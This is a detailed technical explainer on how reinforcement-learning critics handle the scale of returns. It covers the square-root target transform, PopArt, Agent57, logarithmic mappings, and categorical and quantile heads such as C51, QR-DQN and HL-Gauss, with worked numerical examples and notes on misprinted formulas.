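PopArt's readout depends on statistics that change throughout training, and someone has to save them along with the weights. Pohlen and colleagues used a fixed function instead. They trained a DQN-style agent on 42 Atari games with the true rewards and compressed its targets with

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z|+1) − 1) + εz

The sign function gives +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, so h is symmetric for gains and losses. The constant ε is 0.01 in Pohlen and colleagues' agent and 0.001 in R2D2. With ε = 0.001, a return of 100 becomes √101 − 1 + 0.1 = 9.15, and returns of 333 and 1000 become 17.6 and 31.6. If a task gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the raw value by 10 but the head's output by only 3.5.

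The slope of h gives the change in the output when the return changes by one unit:

h′(z) = 1/(2√(|z|+1)) + ε

The transform compresses large returns but does not enlarge tiny ones. With ε = 0.001, its slope is 0.501 at zero, 0.051 at 100 and 0.017 at 1000. Near zero the function is almost a straight line, and a return of 0.01 becomes about 0.005.

The term εz supplies more than half of the slope of h for returns beyond 250,000 if ε is 0.001, and beyond 2,500 if ε is 0.01. A return of one million becomes about 2,000 with the smaller ε and 11,000 with the larger, so recovering raw values from a critic that uses the square-root transform requires knowing ε. The term is included to keep the slope of the inverse from exceeding 1/ε. Without it, the slope of h would fall towards zero as returns grow, and a small error in a large output would become a very large error in raw units.

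To invert h, let x be the head's output and write u for √(|z|+1). Then |x| = u − 1 + ε(u² − 1), which is a quadratic equation in u:

εu² + u − (|x| + 1 + ε) = 0

Its positive root gives u, and |z| = u² − 1. Written out in full,

h⁻¹(x) = sign(x)[((√(1 + 4ε(|x|+1+ε)) − 1)/(2ε))² − 1]

The critic's target is h(r + γh⁻¹(q′)), where q′ is the prediction at the next state. In the three-state cycle at γ = 0.99, a trained critic computes its target for state A as follows:

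1. Take the head's output for the next state, B, which is 9.099.
2. Convert it to raw units with h⁻¹, which gives 99.0.
3. Multiply by γ and add the reward of 3, which gives 101.0.
4. Apply h, which gives 9.201, the correct output for A.

When the agent has several actions to choose from, q′ is the highest output at the next state. Because h is strictly increasing, the action with the highest output also has the highest value after inversion. R2D2 uses an n-step version, which sums n discounted rewards, adds γⁿh⁻¹(q′) with q′ taken from the state n steps ahead, and applies h once to the total.

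### A larger offset flattens the differences

Raising the discount hardly changes the gaps between the states of the cycle in raw units, but it shrinks them after the transform.

| γ | h(A) | h(B) | Raw gap, A − B | Gap after h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.485 | 2.166 | 2.10 | 0.319 |
| 0.99 | 9.201 | 9.099 | 2.01 | 0.102 |
| 0.999 | 31.655 | 31.622 | 2.00 | 0.034 |

(These figures use ε = 0.001 and the exact values. The rounded values that Naik and colleagues print give 0.103 in the middle row.)

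The larger offset moves every state to a flatter part of the curve. At γ = 0.999, the network's correct outputs for A and B are both near 32 and differ by 0.034, or about 0.1 percent. The raw values differ by 2 in 1000, or 0.2 percent, so the transform makes A and B harder to tell apart even in relative terms.

PopArt's output for A stays near 1.2 at every discount because subtracting the running mean removes the offset, whereas h only compresses it. Removing the offset before applying h would avoid the flattening. The centred values of A and B are close to +1 and −1, where h is steep, so their outputs would differ by about 0.83.

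### Noise moves the values that the critic learns

Pohlen and colleagues analyse the transform through the transformed Bellman operator, the rule that replaces every prediction with its expected target:

(T_h Q)(s, a) = E[h(r + γ max h⁻¹(Q(s′, a′)))]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. A fixed point is a set of predictions that the operator leaves unchanged, and training aims to reach one. Ideally the fixed point would be h(Q*), where Q* is the true optimal value, because h⁻¹ would then recover Q* exactly.

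This holds for any strictly increasing h in a deterministic environment, because there is nothing to average and the h at the end of one update cancels the h⁻¹ at the start of the next. Repeated transformed updates therefore give the same result as ordinary updates in raw units, followed by h. It also holds if h multiplies by a positive constant, since scaling values before averaging them is the same as scaling their average. Otherwise it generally fails, because the operator averages after applying h, and the average of h generally differs from h of the average.

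A return that is 0 or 1000 with equal probability has a mean of 500. Its transformed targets are 0 and 31.64. A critic trained with squared error learns their average, 15.82, which h⁻¹ converts to about 273 instead of 500. Raising ε to 0.01 gives 325, because a larger ε makes h closer to linear.

Economists call 273 the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that someone who values money according to h would accept in its place. An agent choosing between this gamble and a certain 300 would take the 300. With losses, the error makes the agent favor the gamble instead. If the return is equally likely to be 0 or −1000, the mean is −500 but the critic's value is −273, so the agent would accept the gamble to avoid a certain loss of 300. The error is proportionally largest for rare rewards. A 1 percent chance of 1000 has a mean of 10, but its certainty equivalent is only 0.73.

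Bootstrapping compounds the error, because each target starts from a prediction that is already too low. Suppose every step pays 100 with a probability of 1 percent and otherwise nothing, so that the average reward is 1. Solving for the fixed point with ε = 0.001 gives these values:

| γ | True value | Value after inverting the critic's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 80.7 |
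| 0.999 | 1000 | 977 |

At γ = 0.99, each update loses the equivalent of 0.19 of reward, which adds up to 19 over an effective horizon of 100. At γ = 0.999, the loss per step is only 0.023, because h is nearly straight over a span of 100 at such high values, but it adds up to about 23 over a horizon of 1000. The bias therefore distorts comparisons between discounts even when h is inverted correctly. The true values in the first two rows differ by a factor of 10, but the recovered values differ by a factor of 24. No readout can correct this from the head's output alone, because the correction depends on how noisy the rewards were.

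The certainty equivalent describes only critics trained with squared error, but Pohlen and colleagues' agent uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 1 and linear beyond that. Errors larger than 1 therefore all produce gradients of the same size. For the 0-or-1000 return, the gradients from the two outcomes cancel over almost the whole range between them. At ε = 0.01, any output from 1 to 39.6 minimises the loss, which corresponds to raw values from about 3 to 961. An untransformed critic with a Huber loss has the same problem, so h doesn't cause it.

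Training may also not reach a fixed point. The usual proof that it does shows that the operator is a contraction, meaning that it always brings two different sets of predictions closer together. Pohlen and colleagues prove this for noisy environments when γ is below ε/(½+ε), which is about 0.02 at ε = 0.01. They trained with γ = 0.999, which this proof doesn't cover, and left closing the gap to later work.

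Their condition is sufficient but far from necessary. It multiplies the steepest slope of h, which occurs at zero, by the steepest slope of h⁻¹, which occurs at very large values. A single target combines the two only if a large negative reward cancels a large future value. The target changes with the next prediction at a rate of γh′(r+γz)/h′(z), where z is the next value in raw units. If rewards and predictions are never negative, this rate never exceeds √γ, so the operator is a contraction for every γ below 1. In such tasks, a critic that stores its values in a table will converge to the fixed point, so the theoretical concern is where that point lies.

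### The evidence from Atari

Pohlen and colleagues tested h directly in an ablation, removing one component of their agent at a time, on six games: Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest, Hero and Kangaroo. Without the transform, the agent remained stable but scored significantly worse. Stability at γ = 0.999 came from a different component, the temporal consistency loss, which penalises updates that change the prediction at the next state. Without that loss, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance later collapsed, and the program often crashed with numerical errors.

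Pohlen and colleagues also replaced h with PopArt. The resulting agent learned some games but did significantly worse overall. They suggest that the human demonstrations put PopArt at a disadvantage. A quarter of every training batch came from an expert player, so very large rewards appeared from the start, before the running statistics had adapted. The result is therefore weak evidence about agents that discover large rewards gradually. The experiments are also a weak test of the noise problem, because the standard Atari emulator is deterministic.

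R2D2 used the transform in a recurrent agent with a default discount of 0.997 and no reward clipping. In *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues report that R2D2 quadrupled the previous best result on the 57 Atari games with one set of hyperparameters. Their work focuses on how to train a recurrent network from stored experience, so the score can't be credited to h, but it does show that an agent using h can play very well. MuZero, a later agent that plans with a learned model, applies the same h before a categorical head.

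### Agent57: 32 discounts and a sum of transformed values

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) extended this line of agents and beat the human benchmark on all 57 games. Agent57 learns 32 policies at once. Each policy j has its own discount γⱼ, between 0.99 and 0.9999, and its own weight βⱼ on an intrinsic reward, a bonus the agent gives itself for reaching unfamiliar situations. The game's own reward is called the extrinsic reward. Exploratory policies have a large βⱼ and a short horizon (low γⱼ), while policies that focus on the score have a small βⱼ and a long horizon.

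The network receives j as an extra input, so the same weights produce 32 different values for one screen and one action. For a constant reward of 1, the raw value is 100 at the lowest discount and 10,000 at the highest. With ε = 0.001, h reduces these to 9.15 and 109. This cuts the ratio between them from 100 to about 12, but a reader still needs to know j to interpret the critic's output.

Agent57 never has to compare values across discounts, because a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which of several options gives the highest reward, picks the policy for each episode and evaluates it by the undiscounted game score. Being able to change the discount matters because no single discount suits every game. R2D2 with a fixed γ of 0.9999 beat the human benchmark in Skiing, where the reward comes only at the end, but the same setting made training very unstable across the full set of games.

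An earlier agent, Never Give Up, used one network for the combined reward. Badia and colleagues tested it in an empty 15 × 15 room with a single coin, worth 1, that ended the episode. The score-seeking policy should take the shortest path to the coin, while the exploratory policy should avoid the coin and visit the rest of the room. As the weight on the intrinsic reward grew, the score-seeking policy performed worse, because one network had to represent very different values for different j. Agent57 uses separate networks for the extrinsic and intrinsic values, which made learning much more robust in this room. Going back to one network reduced Agent57's performance on ten difficult Atari games by more than 20 percent.

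Two networks need a rule for combining their outputs, Qₑ and Qᵢ. If both are transformed values, the consistent rule converts them to raw units, adds them and transforms the sum:

Q = h(h⁻¹(Qₑ) + βⱼh⁻¹(Qᵢ))

Badia and colleagues derive this rule but use the plain sum Qₑ + βⱼQᵢ, because the choice made little difference to performance. However, applying h⁻¹ to the plain sum can give a value far from the true combined return. For example, if the return from each source is 100 and βⱼ is set to 1 for simplicity, each network outputs 9.15 and the sum is 18.3. h⁻¹ converts that to 358, but the true total is 200.

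The plain sum can also change which action looks best, because it favours a mixture of the two rewards over a large amount of either. An action with an extrinsic return of 1000 and no intrinsic return gets 31.6, while an action with 400 of each, a total of only 800, gets 38.8 and ranks higher. Recovering values in raw units requires inverting each network's output before adding them. Schaul and colleagues cite this kind of later combination as a reason to keep values at their original scale.

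The appendix to *Agent57* also writes the transformed operator as h(r + γE[h⁻¹(q′)]), with the average inside h, whereas Pohlen and colleagues put it outside. Under the appendix's definition, averaging happens in raw units, so noise causes no bias. Training, however, applies h to each sampled target, and the squared error then averages the transformed targets, so the certainty-equivalent problem returns. The proof of the consistent rule relies on the average being inside h, so it holds only approximately for noisy samples.

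### A missing square and the test that catches it

The same appendix prints the inverse without the square:

sign(x)[(√(1 + 4ε(|x|+1+ε)) − 1)/(2ε) − 1]

In the derivation above, the fraction is u, so this formula returns u − 1 where it should return u² − 1. Pohlen and colleagues include the square, and substitution confirms that they are correct. A round-trip test, which applies h to known numbers, then applies the supposed inverse and checks whether the original numbers come back, exposes the error.

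| Starting value | With the square | Without the square |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.05 |
| 1000 | 1000 | 30.6 |
| −100 | −100 | −9.05 |

Zero passes whether or not the formula is correct, so the list of test values needs large numbers of both signs. The comparison also needs some tolerance for rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, the correct formula can be off by a few thousandths at 1000 because it subtracts 1 from a number only slightly larger than 1.

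An agent trained with the misprinted inverse would be extremely short-sighted. For a constant reward of 1 at γ = 0.99, its targets would settle at a raw value of 1.6 instead of 100. Agent57 learned games that require long foresight, so the error is probably only in the printed formula. Anyone who copies that formula to convert a critic's outputs back to raw values would still get wrong results.

The round-trip test can't detect a wrong ε if h and h⁻¹ share it. Suppose a critic was trained with ε = 0.001 and someone decodes its outputs with ε = 0.01. The test still passes, but an output of 31.64, which stands for 1000, decodes to 671. Catching this error requires the training configuration or a state whose return is known.

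### Averaging before the logarithm

A different mapping deals with the noise bias directly. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, adopt Pohlen and colleagues' general approach but replace h with a logarithm:

f(x) = c ln(x + γᵏ) + d

The constant c stretches the output, d shifts it, and k sets the smallest value the critic can represent accurately, roughly γᵏ. The mapping also depends on the discount γ, so its inverse, e^((x−d)/c) − γᵏ, requires γ as well as the three constants.

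The experiments were meant to explain why low discount factors work badly in tasks with rare rewards. They used a chain of 50 states with a positive reward at the left end and a negative one at the right, where the best policy always goes left. The critic was linear, and its features grouped neighbouring states. Final performance dropped sharply when the discount factor fell below a threshold, and wider groups raised that threshold. A table with one entry per state worked at every discount factor.

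Low discount factors are commonly thought to hurt performance because they shrink the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. Van Seijen and colleagues found that performance hardly changed when they multiplied all rewards by 100, which made the gaps 100 times larger, or when they added 100 to every action value, which made the gaps much smaller relative to the values. They concluded that the problem is how much the gaps differ from state to state, which they measured by the standard deviation of log₁₀ of the action gap.

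A simplified chain shows why a logarithm helps. Suppose moves always succeed and the only reward is a 1 at the left end. In a state m steps from the reward, going left has value γ^(m−1) and going right has value γ^(m+1), so the gap is γ^(m−1)(1−γ²), which shrinks as m grows. After taking logarithms, the gap is 2 ln(1/γ) in every state, as long as the values are well above γᵏ.

A logarithm bends more sharply than a square root at large values, so averaging after applying it would produce a serious noise bias. Van Seijen and colleagues therefore split each update in two. They first convert the current prediction to raw units and move it a fraction β_reg of the way towards the raw target. They then apply f to the result and move the network's output a fraction β_log of the way towards that. The intermediate value stays close to the current prediction, so f is nearly linear between them and almost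 all the averaging happens in raw units.

The same two steps would work with h. For the 0-or-1000 return, β_reg = 0.1 and a small β_log would raise the learned value from 273 to about 488, and lowering β_reg to 0.01 would raise it to about 499. Learning would be slower, because the effective step size is the product of β_reg and β_log.

Logarithms can't take negative inputs, so the method trains two critics, one on the positive rewards and one on the size of the negative rewards. It converts both outputs to raw units before subtracting the second from the first. Agent57's plain sum omits this conversion. The simpler alternative of adding a constant inside the logarithm did not equalize the action gaps at low discount factors.

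For critics stored in a table, van Seijen and colleagues prove that the recovered values converge to the true optimal values even in noisy environments. As is usual for a step size, the product of the two fractions must stay between 0 and 1, with an infinite sum over time and a finite sum of squares. β_reg must also shrink to zero. When β_reg was fixed at 1, which restores the one-step averaging, the error on a noisy version of the chain never came close to zero.

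On the full chain, the logarithmic learner performed well at all discounts, including those where ordinary Q-learning had failed. This supports the uneven-gaps explanation, but imperfectly, because the learner did well even though the gaps became even only in the critic for positive rewards. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that avoiding a penalty usually requires less foresight than reaching a distant reward.

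They also built the method into DQN and tested it on 55 Atari games, adding noise by repeating the previous action 25 percent of the time. When they compared discount factors on six of the games, ordinary DQN did best at γ = 0.99 and the logarithmic version at 0.96. Much lower discount factors did worse. They report strong results at 0.96 but doubt that the lower discount factor alone explains them. With their setting of k = 100, γᵏ is about 0.017 at γ = 0.96, so a reward of 1 about 100 steps away is discounted to the smallest value the method can represent accurately.

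## Categorical and quantile heads: scale stored in bins or outputs

PopArt and the square-root transform both keep one output per action and change its units. A categorical head instead has many outputs per action, one for each of a fixed set of possible returns. The head turns these outputs into probabilities, and the value estimate is the average return under those probabilities. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) introduced the best-known example, C51, which is named after its 51 possible returns.

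### One C51 update, step by step

The possible returns, or atoms, together make up the support. On Atari, C51 spaces its atoms evenly from V_min = −10 to V_max = 10, so neighbours are 0.4 apart. For each action, the network outputs 51 unrestricted numbers called logits. An update on one transition with reward r works as follows:

1. Apply the softmax function to the next state's logits. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, which gives 51 probabilities for each action.
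2. Find the next action with the highest mean return, Σ pᵢzᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of atom zᵢ, and keep that action's probabilities.
3. Move every atom z to r + γz, or simply to r if the episode has ended.
4. Clip any moved atom that falls outside the support to the nearer end.
5. Project the result onto the original atoms by splitting each moved atom's probability between its two nearest neighbours, so that their weighted average equals the moved position.
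6. Take a gradient step to reduce the cross-entropy −Σ mᵢ log pᵢ, where mᵢ are the projected probabilities and pᵢ are now the network's predictions for the current state and action.

With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, for example, the atom at 4.0 moves to 4.96. Projection gives 60 percent of its probability to the atom at 4.8 and 40 percent to the one at 5.2, which keeps the mean at 4.96. The atom at 9.6 would move to 10.504, so step 4 clips it to 10. *XQCfD* (2026), a control agent, uses the same projection and clipping.

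Except when it clips targets, this procedure preserves means in raw units. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the average of the target probabilities, so averaging noisy targets introduces no bias. With atoms from 0 to 1000, a critic trained on the 0-or-1000 return puts half of the probability on each end and predicts a mean of 500. The squared-error critic with the square-root transform gave 273 for the same return.

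The logits themselves have no units. Adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing, and the atoms enter only in the readout. If we number the atoms from 0 to 50, the readout is

value = V_min + (atom spacing) × (average atom number)

This has the same form as PopArt's σn + μ, with two constants that the designer sets before training. Suppose the top atom has a probability of 0.75 and the one below it 0.25. On a support of ±10 the value is 9.9, and on a support of ±100 the same probabilities give 99. The support even determines where learning starts, because an untrained head with roughly equal probabilities reads out the midpoint. (Some agents space their bins exponentially, in which case the readout needs the position of every bin.)

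### A ceiling of 10 and a horizon of 100

Bellemare and colleagues chose the limits of ±10 in preliminary experiments on five games and otherwise kept DQN's training setup. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) lists a discount of 0.99 for its own runs of C51 with the same limits. At that discount, a clipped reward of 1 at every step is worth 100, ten times the critic's upper limit. One such reward every ten steps brings the average value to 10, and eleven in a row before an episode ends are also enough to reach the limit.

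The three-state cycle shows what happens at the ceiling. These are the values that C51's update settles on with atoms from −10 to 10:

| State | True value, γ = 0.9 | C51, γ = 0.9 | True value, γ = 0.99 | C51, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.07 | 9.98 | 101.01 | 10 |
| C | 9.96 | 8.98 | 100.00 | 9.90 |
| B | 8.97 | 8.08 | 99.00 | 9.80 |
| Gap, A − B | 2.10 | 1.90 | 2.01 | 0.20 |

At γ = 0.9, the true values of B and C would fit under the ceiling, but the critic still gets them wrong because it bootstraps them from A. At γ = 0.99, none of the critic's three values reflects the size of the reward. The value of A is the ceiling, C is γ times the ceiling and B is γ² times the ceiling, so the output only indicates how many steps away the clipped state is. Any reward of about 0.9 or more for leaving A produces the same probabilities. The true value of A is 34 if that reward is 1 and 10,101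 if it is 300, but no inverse function can distinguish these tasks because their outputs are identical.

The states are still in the right order, which may help explain why C51 played well despite its low ceiling. Over 57 games, its mean score was 701 percent of the human score and its median was 178 percent, compared with 228 and 79 percent for DQN. (The first version of the paper gave C51's mean as 1010 percent, which an erratum corrected.) But saturation can destroy the ranking of actions. If the agent in state A could choose between a reward of 3 and a reward of 1, both leading to B, step 4 would clip both targets to 10 and the critic would rate the actions equally. Bellemare and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded support treats all returns beyond its ends as equivalent. They were surprised that clipping DQN's values in a similar way made it much worse in most games.

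Saturation is visible in the probabilities. In the cycle at γ = 0.99, state A has all its probability on the top atom. State C has 75 percent there and 25 percent on the next atom down, and B has 56, 38 and 6 percent on the top three. The mean alone may not show the problem. If the return is 0 or 1000 with equal chance and the support ends at 600, the critic puts half of the probability on 0 and half on 600. Its value is then 300, which is well inside the support, but the true value is 500. A lot of probability on an end atom suggests saturation but doesn't prove it, since a guaranteed return of exactly V_max also puts all the probability on the top atom. A more direct test is to log how much of each target's probability step 4 clips.

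A wider support avoids the ceiling but makes small differences harder to see. The next table gives the narrowest symmetric support that can hold the cycle's values, still with 51 atoms.

| γ | Support | Atom spacing | Gap between A and B, in atom spacings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | ±11.07 | 0.44 | 4.75 |
| 0.99 | ±101.01 | 4.04 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | ±1001 | 40.0 | 0.05 |

The support must grow with the offset, while the gap between the values of A and B stays near 2. The readout can still represent this gap exactly by moving a little probability between neighbouring atoms, but at γ = 0.999 the correct probabilities for A and B are nearly identical. Subtracting the average reward first, as in reward centering, would allow a narrow support at every discount.

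### Quantile heads: no ceiling, but a threshold in reward units

C51 learns probabilities for a fixed set of returns, while QR-DQN (2018) fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. For each action, QR-DQN's network outputs N numbers (200 in the original agent), and output i estimates the return that a fraction τᵢ = (i − ½)/N of outcomes fall below. The value estimate is the average of the N outputs.

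To build targets, the agent adds r to γ times each of the next state's outputs. It then compares every target with every current output. The loss is τᵢ times the distance between them if the target is above output i, and (1 − τᵢ) times the distance if it is below. For the output with τ = 0.9, the loss for being too low is nine times the loss for being too high by the same amount, so the output rises until only a tenth of the targets are above it. The outputs can take any value, so the method needs no projection and sets no upper limit on value.

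For the 0-or-1000 return, half of the quantile outputs go to 0 and half to 1000, so their mean is 500. In the cycle at γ = 0.99, every output for state A goes to 101.01 because the return is certain. The outputs are in the units of the targets and contain the full offset. If the agent clips its rewards or transforms its targets, the outputs are in clipped or transformed units, and interpreting them still requires the steps described for those schemes.

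The number of outputs affects the accuracy of their average. Suppose the return is 1000 with a 1 percent chance and otherwise 0, so the mean is 10. With 200 outputs, the top two go to 1000 and the average is correct. With 32 outputs, the highest τ is 0.984, which is below 0.99, so all the outputs go to 0 and the average is 0. C51's projection would preserve the mean here if 1000 is inside the support.

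The scale of returns still affects a quantile head through its loss. The absolute error in quantile regression has a kink at zero, so QR-DQN usually replaces it with the Huber loss, which switches from quadratic to linear at a threshold κ, usually 1 in the units of the targets. If returns are 0 and 1000, almost all errors are far beyond the threshold, and the outputs are close to true quantiles. If returns are 0 and 0.1, every error is in the quadratic part, and the loss is minimized by expectiles, a kind of weighted mean, instead of quantiles.

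The average of expectiles is generally not the mean. If we divide the rare reward above by 10,000, it becomes a 1 percent chance of 0.1, with a mean of 0.001. Fully minimising the loss on sampled returns gives 200 outputs that average 0.0037. Multiplying by 10,000 gives 37 instead of 10, even though only the units have changed. Comparing quantile critics therefore requires knowing κ relative to the size of the returns. If a return is high or low with equal chance, this error is zero by symmetry.

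Quantile heads are also used in language-model training. *Start Classifying* (2026) contrasts its own method, which uses a categorical head, with DisPPO, which learns the distribution of returns by quantile regression.

### Encoding a single number

A categorical head can also learn from scalar targets if they are first converted into probabilities over the bins. Two-hot encoding splits the probability between the two bins nearest the target, as C51's projection does with one moved atom. HL-Gauss, which Ehsan Imani and Martha White proposed in 2018 for regression, centers a bell curve on the target and gives each bin the area under the curve within that bin. Farebrother and colleagues recommend a standard deviation of 0.75 bin widths.

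For a target of 5.1 and bins 0.4 apart, the curve's standard deviation is 0.3 and the encodings are:

| Bin centre | Two-hot | HL-Gauss |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 4.4 | 0 | 0.046 |
| 4.8 | 0.25 | 0.322 |
| 5.2 | 0.75 | 0.472 |
| 5.6 | 0 | 0.149 |
| 6.0 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Average | 5.1 | 5.1 |

The readout is the same average as in C51. *Stop Regressing* swaps the two weights in its printed formula for two-hot encoding. With bins at 4.8 and 5.2, that formula would give 4.8 the larger share of a target of 5.1 and decode it as 4.9. A test with a number halfway between two bins would not catch the error.

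HL-Gauss also needs room at the ends of the support. If the last bin's outer edge is at 10, half of the bell curve for a target of 10 falls outside the support. Rescaling the remaining half to sum to 1 gives a mean of about 9.72 with these bins. Bootstrapping passes such errors on to earlier states, so the support should extend beyond the largest expected target.

### A distribution of returns or a spread from the encoding

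C51 and HL-Gauss heads both output a softmax over bins, but the spread of probability can mean different things. For example, if a coin toss decides whether the agent receives 0 or 1000, the targets in the state just before the toss are 0 and 1000 in equal numbers, so C51, two-hot and HL-Gauss critics all learn two peaks. One step earlier, with γ = 0.99, C51 discounts both peaks and puts half of the probability at 0 and half around 990. The two-hot and HL-Gauss critics first reduce the next state's distribution to its mean of 500, so their target is 495 and they learn one narrow peak. All three critics give the correct mean for this earlier state, but only C51's distribution shows that the outcome is uncertain.

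Part of C51's spread also comes from the algorithm rather than the task. The cycle is deterministic, yet state B has probability on three atoms, with a standard deviation of 0.24, because each projection slightly blurs the distribution. Bellemare and colleagues saw this on Atari, where many distributions looked close to bell curves even though the games were deterministic. Some of the spread they found did reflect uncertainty the agent faced. In Pong, the exact timing of a reward depends on internal game memory that the agent can't see, and C51 learned two peaks, one for a reward still to come and one for a reward already received.

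They also prove that while the agent is improving its policy, the means converge to the optimal values but the distributions may keep changing, for instance if the agent switches between two actions with equal means and different risks. Comparing spreads between critics therefore requires knowing how each critic's targets were computed and whether its policy had settled.

How far a target looks ahead matters as much as the encoding. PPO's parameter λ sets how much a target relies on actual rewards instead of the critic's later predictions. *Start Classifying* sets λ to 1, so the target at every point in a language model's answer is the final result, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The method encodes each scalar target with HL-Gauss, but its critic trains on both outcomes and can learn a peak at each, although PPO uses only the mean of the distribution. In a published example,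 the predicted distribution has mass near both 0 and 1 early in a solution, and later concentrates near 1 if the solution is correct or near 0 if it is wrong.

### How categorical heads compare with squared error

Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN with squared error and with all three categorical targets on 60 Atari games, using five runs of 200 million frames per game. HL-Gauss performed best, followed by C51, squared error and two-hot. HL-Gauss beat squared error in about three quarters of the games. Since it also beat C51 without modelling the distribution of returns, they suggest that much of C51's advantage over squared error comes from its loss function.

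A control experiment supports this. A network with the same softmax output but trained with squared error did no better than ordinary DQN. Its output was also bounded, so the bound alone can't explain the gains either.

HL-Gauss's advantage over squared error depended on noise. In the main experiments, the games repeated the agent's previous action 25 percent of the time. When Farebrother and colleagues turned this off, making the games deterministic, HL-Gauss and squared error performed about equally well, and both beat C51. (A figure caption in the paper reverses the two settings, but the text and the main experiments agree.) They also added random noise to the rewards in a fixed dataset, and HL-Gauss lost less performance than squared error as the noise grew. But the noise was never negative, and at the highest level it raised the average reward by 0.5 per step, which at γ = 0.99 could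 raise a value by as much as 50. If the support stayed at ±10, the test mixed the effect of noise with the effects of shifting values upward and capping them at 10.

Changing targets seem to be another part of the explanation. Most of the gain disappeared when the critic evaluated one fixed policy instead of bootstrapping from the best action. Farebrother and colleagues also trained networks to predict a number from an image, and raised all the targets in steps from around 0 to around 32. The network trained with squared error became slower to fit each new set of targets, but the categorical networks, with 101 bins from −40 to 40, reached about the same error every time. The rising targets resemble those of a critic whose offset grows as its policy improves, which suggests that bins can make a large offset easier to learn as long as the support covers it.

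The gains were larger in some bigger networks. HL-Gauss raised scores by about 30 percent in Atari agents with mixture-of-experts layers, and it raised peak performance by 67 percent in a simulated robot that picked up kitchen objects.

### Language-model critics with a known range

A fixed support suits tasks whose returns have known limits. *Start Classifying* trains language models with PPO on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Because γ = 1 and the only reward comes at the end, the value is the probability of success, which cannot exceed 1 even though the effective horizon is infinite. The critic has 101 bins from −0.1 to 1.1, and the extra 0.1 at each end keeps the bell curves centred on 0 and 1 inside the support.

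The experiment changed only the critic in PPO. The scores below are Qwen2.5-Math-7B's averages over five competition benchmarks. The first column gives the percentage of correct answers, and the second gives the percentage of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Critic | Correct answers | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.88 | 38.48 |
| Two bins, success and failure | 15.50 | 45.67 |
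| 101 bins, nearest bin only | 14.86 | 43.55 |
| 101 bins, two-hot | 17.55 | 45.00 |
| 101 bins, HL-Gauss | 18.74 | 48.06 |

Two-hot beat squared error here, unlike on Atari. Using only the nearest bin gave the fewest correct answers. Rounding 0 and 1 to the nearest bin changes them by only about 0.001, so lost precision can't explain the difference, which must come from the smoothing or from chance variation between training runs. HL-Gauss also improved a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, from 15.33 to 17.18 percent correct.

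Two other tasks had different rewards and so different supports. For mathematics with a code tool, the bins ran from −1.1 to 2.2, and accuracy rose from 37.45 to 39.15 percent. For answering questions with a search engine, the bins ran from −1.1 to 1.1, and accuracy rose from 44.91 to 47.13 percent. The same probabilities give different values in these critics. For example, equal probability on every bin gives 0.5 in the earlier mathematics critic, 0.55 in the code-tool critic and 0 in the search critic.

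The HL-Gauss values were also more accurate. *Start Classifying* estimated the true chance of success at points within solutions by generating 256 continuations from each point. The Brier score, a measure of squared error in predicted probabilities, was 19.4 percent lower for HL-Gauss than for the squared-error critic. The squared-error critic was especially overconfident about solutions that were likely to fail.

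*Start Classifying* also reports that penalties for failures averaged 0.597 under squared error, while bonuses for successes averaged 0.227. Under HL-Gauss, both averaged about 0.46. This balance is weaker evidence of accuracy. A perfectly calibrated critic's bonuses and penalties cancel out overall, so their averages are equal only if successes and failures are equally common.

### Control agents that scale rewards to fit the bins

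Robot-control tasks seldom have such convenient limits, so several recent agents shrink their rewards until the returns fit. SimbaV2, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built on the SAC algorithm, has a C51-style head with atoms between G_min and G_max. It keeps a running discounted sum of past rewards, and divides each reward by the larger of two numbers:

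- the standard deviation of that sum
- the largest sum so far, divided by G_max

The first resembles the divisor in PPO's reward scaling, which gave A a scaled value of 123 in the cycle at γ = 0.99. The second is meant to keep returns inside the support. If G_max is 10, the second is 101.01/10, or 10.1. This is larger than the standard deviation of 0.82, so the agent divides by 10.1. The correct scaled values are then 10 for A, 9.9 for C and 9.80 for B.

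These are the same three values C51 produced when it reached its ceiling, but here multiplying by the stored 10.1 recovers 101, 100 and 99. Someone who sees only the outputs can't tell whether the critic scaled its rewards or lost the information. In practice, a C51-style critic would settle somewhat below these scaled values, because projection spreads probability around each value and the ceiling cuts off the upper part.

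Lee and colleagues give a rule for the running sum that multiplies the previous sum by 1 − γ, where other methods multiply by γ. As written, the rule would discard almost all of the previous sum at each step. In the cycle, it would divide rewards by only 1.4 and leave A at 72, far above the ceiling. It is probably a misprint, but anyone reconstructing the scale should check the code.

They tested SimbaV2 on 57 simulated control tasks with a million steps of training each. The average normalized score of the full agent was 0.892, compared with 0.780 for its predecessor, Simba. They also removed parts of the value estimation one at a time:

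| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full SimbaV2 | 0.892 |
| Without the limit that keeps returns in the support | 0.868 |
| Without reward scaling | 0.852 |
| With squared error instead of a categorical head | 0.846 |

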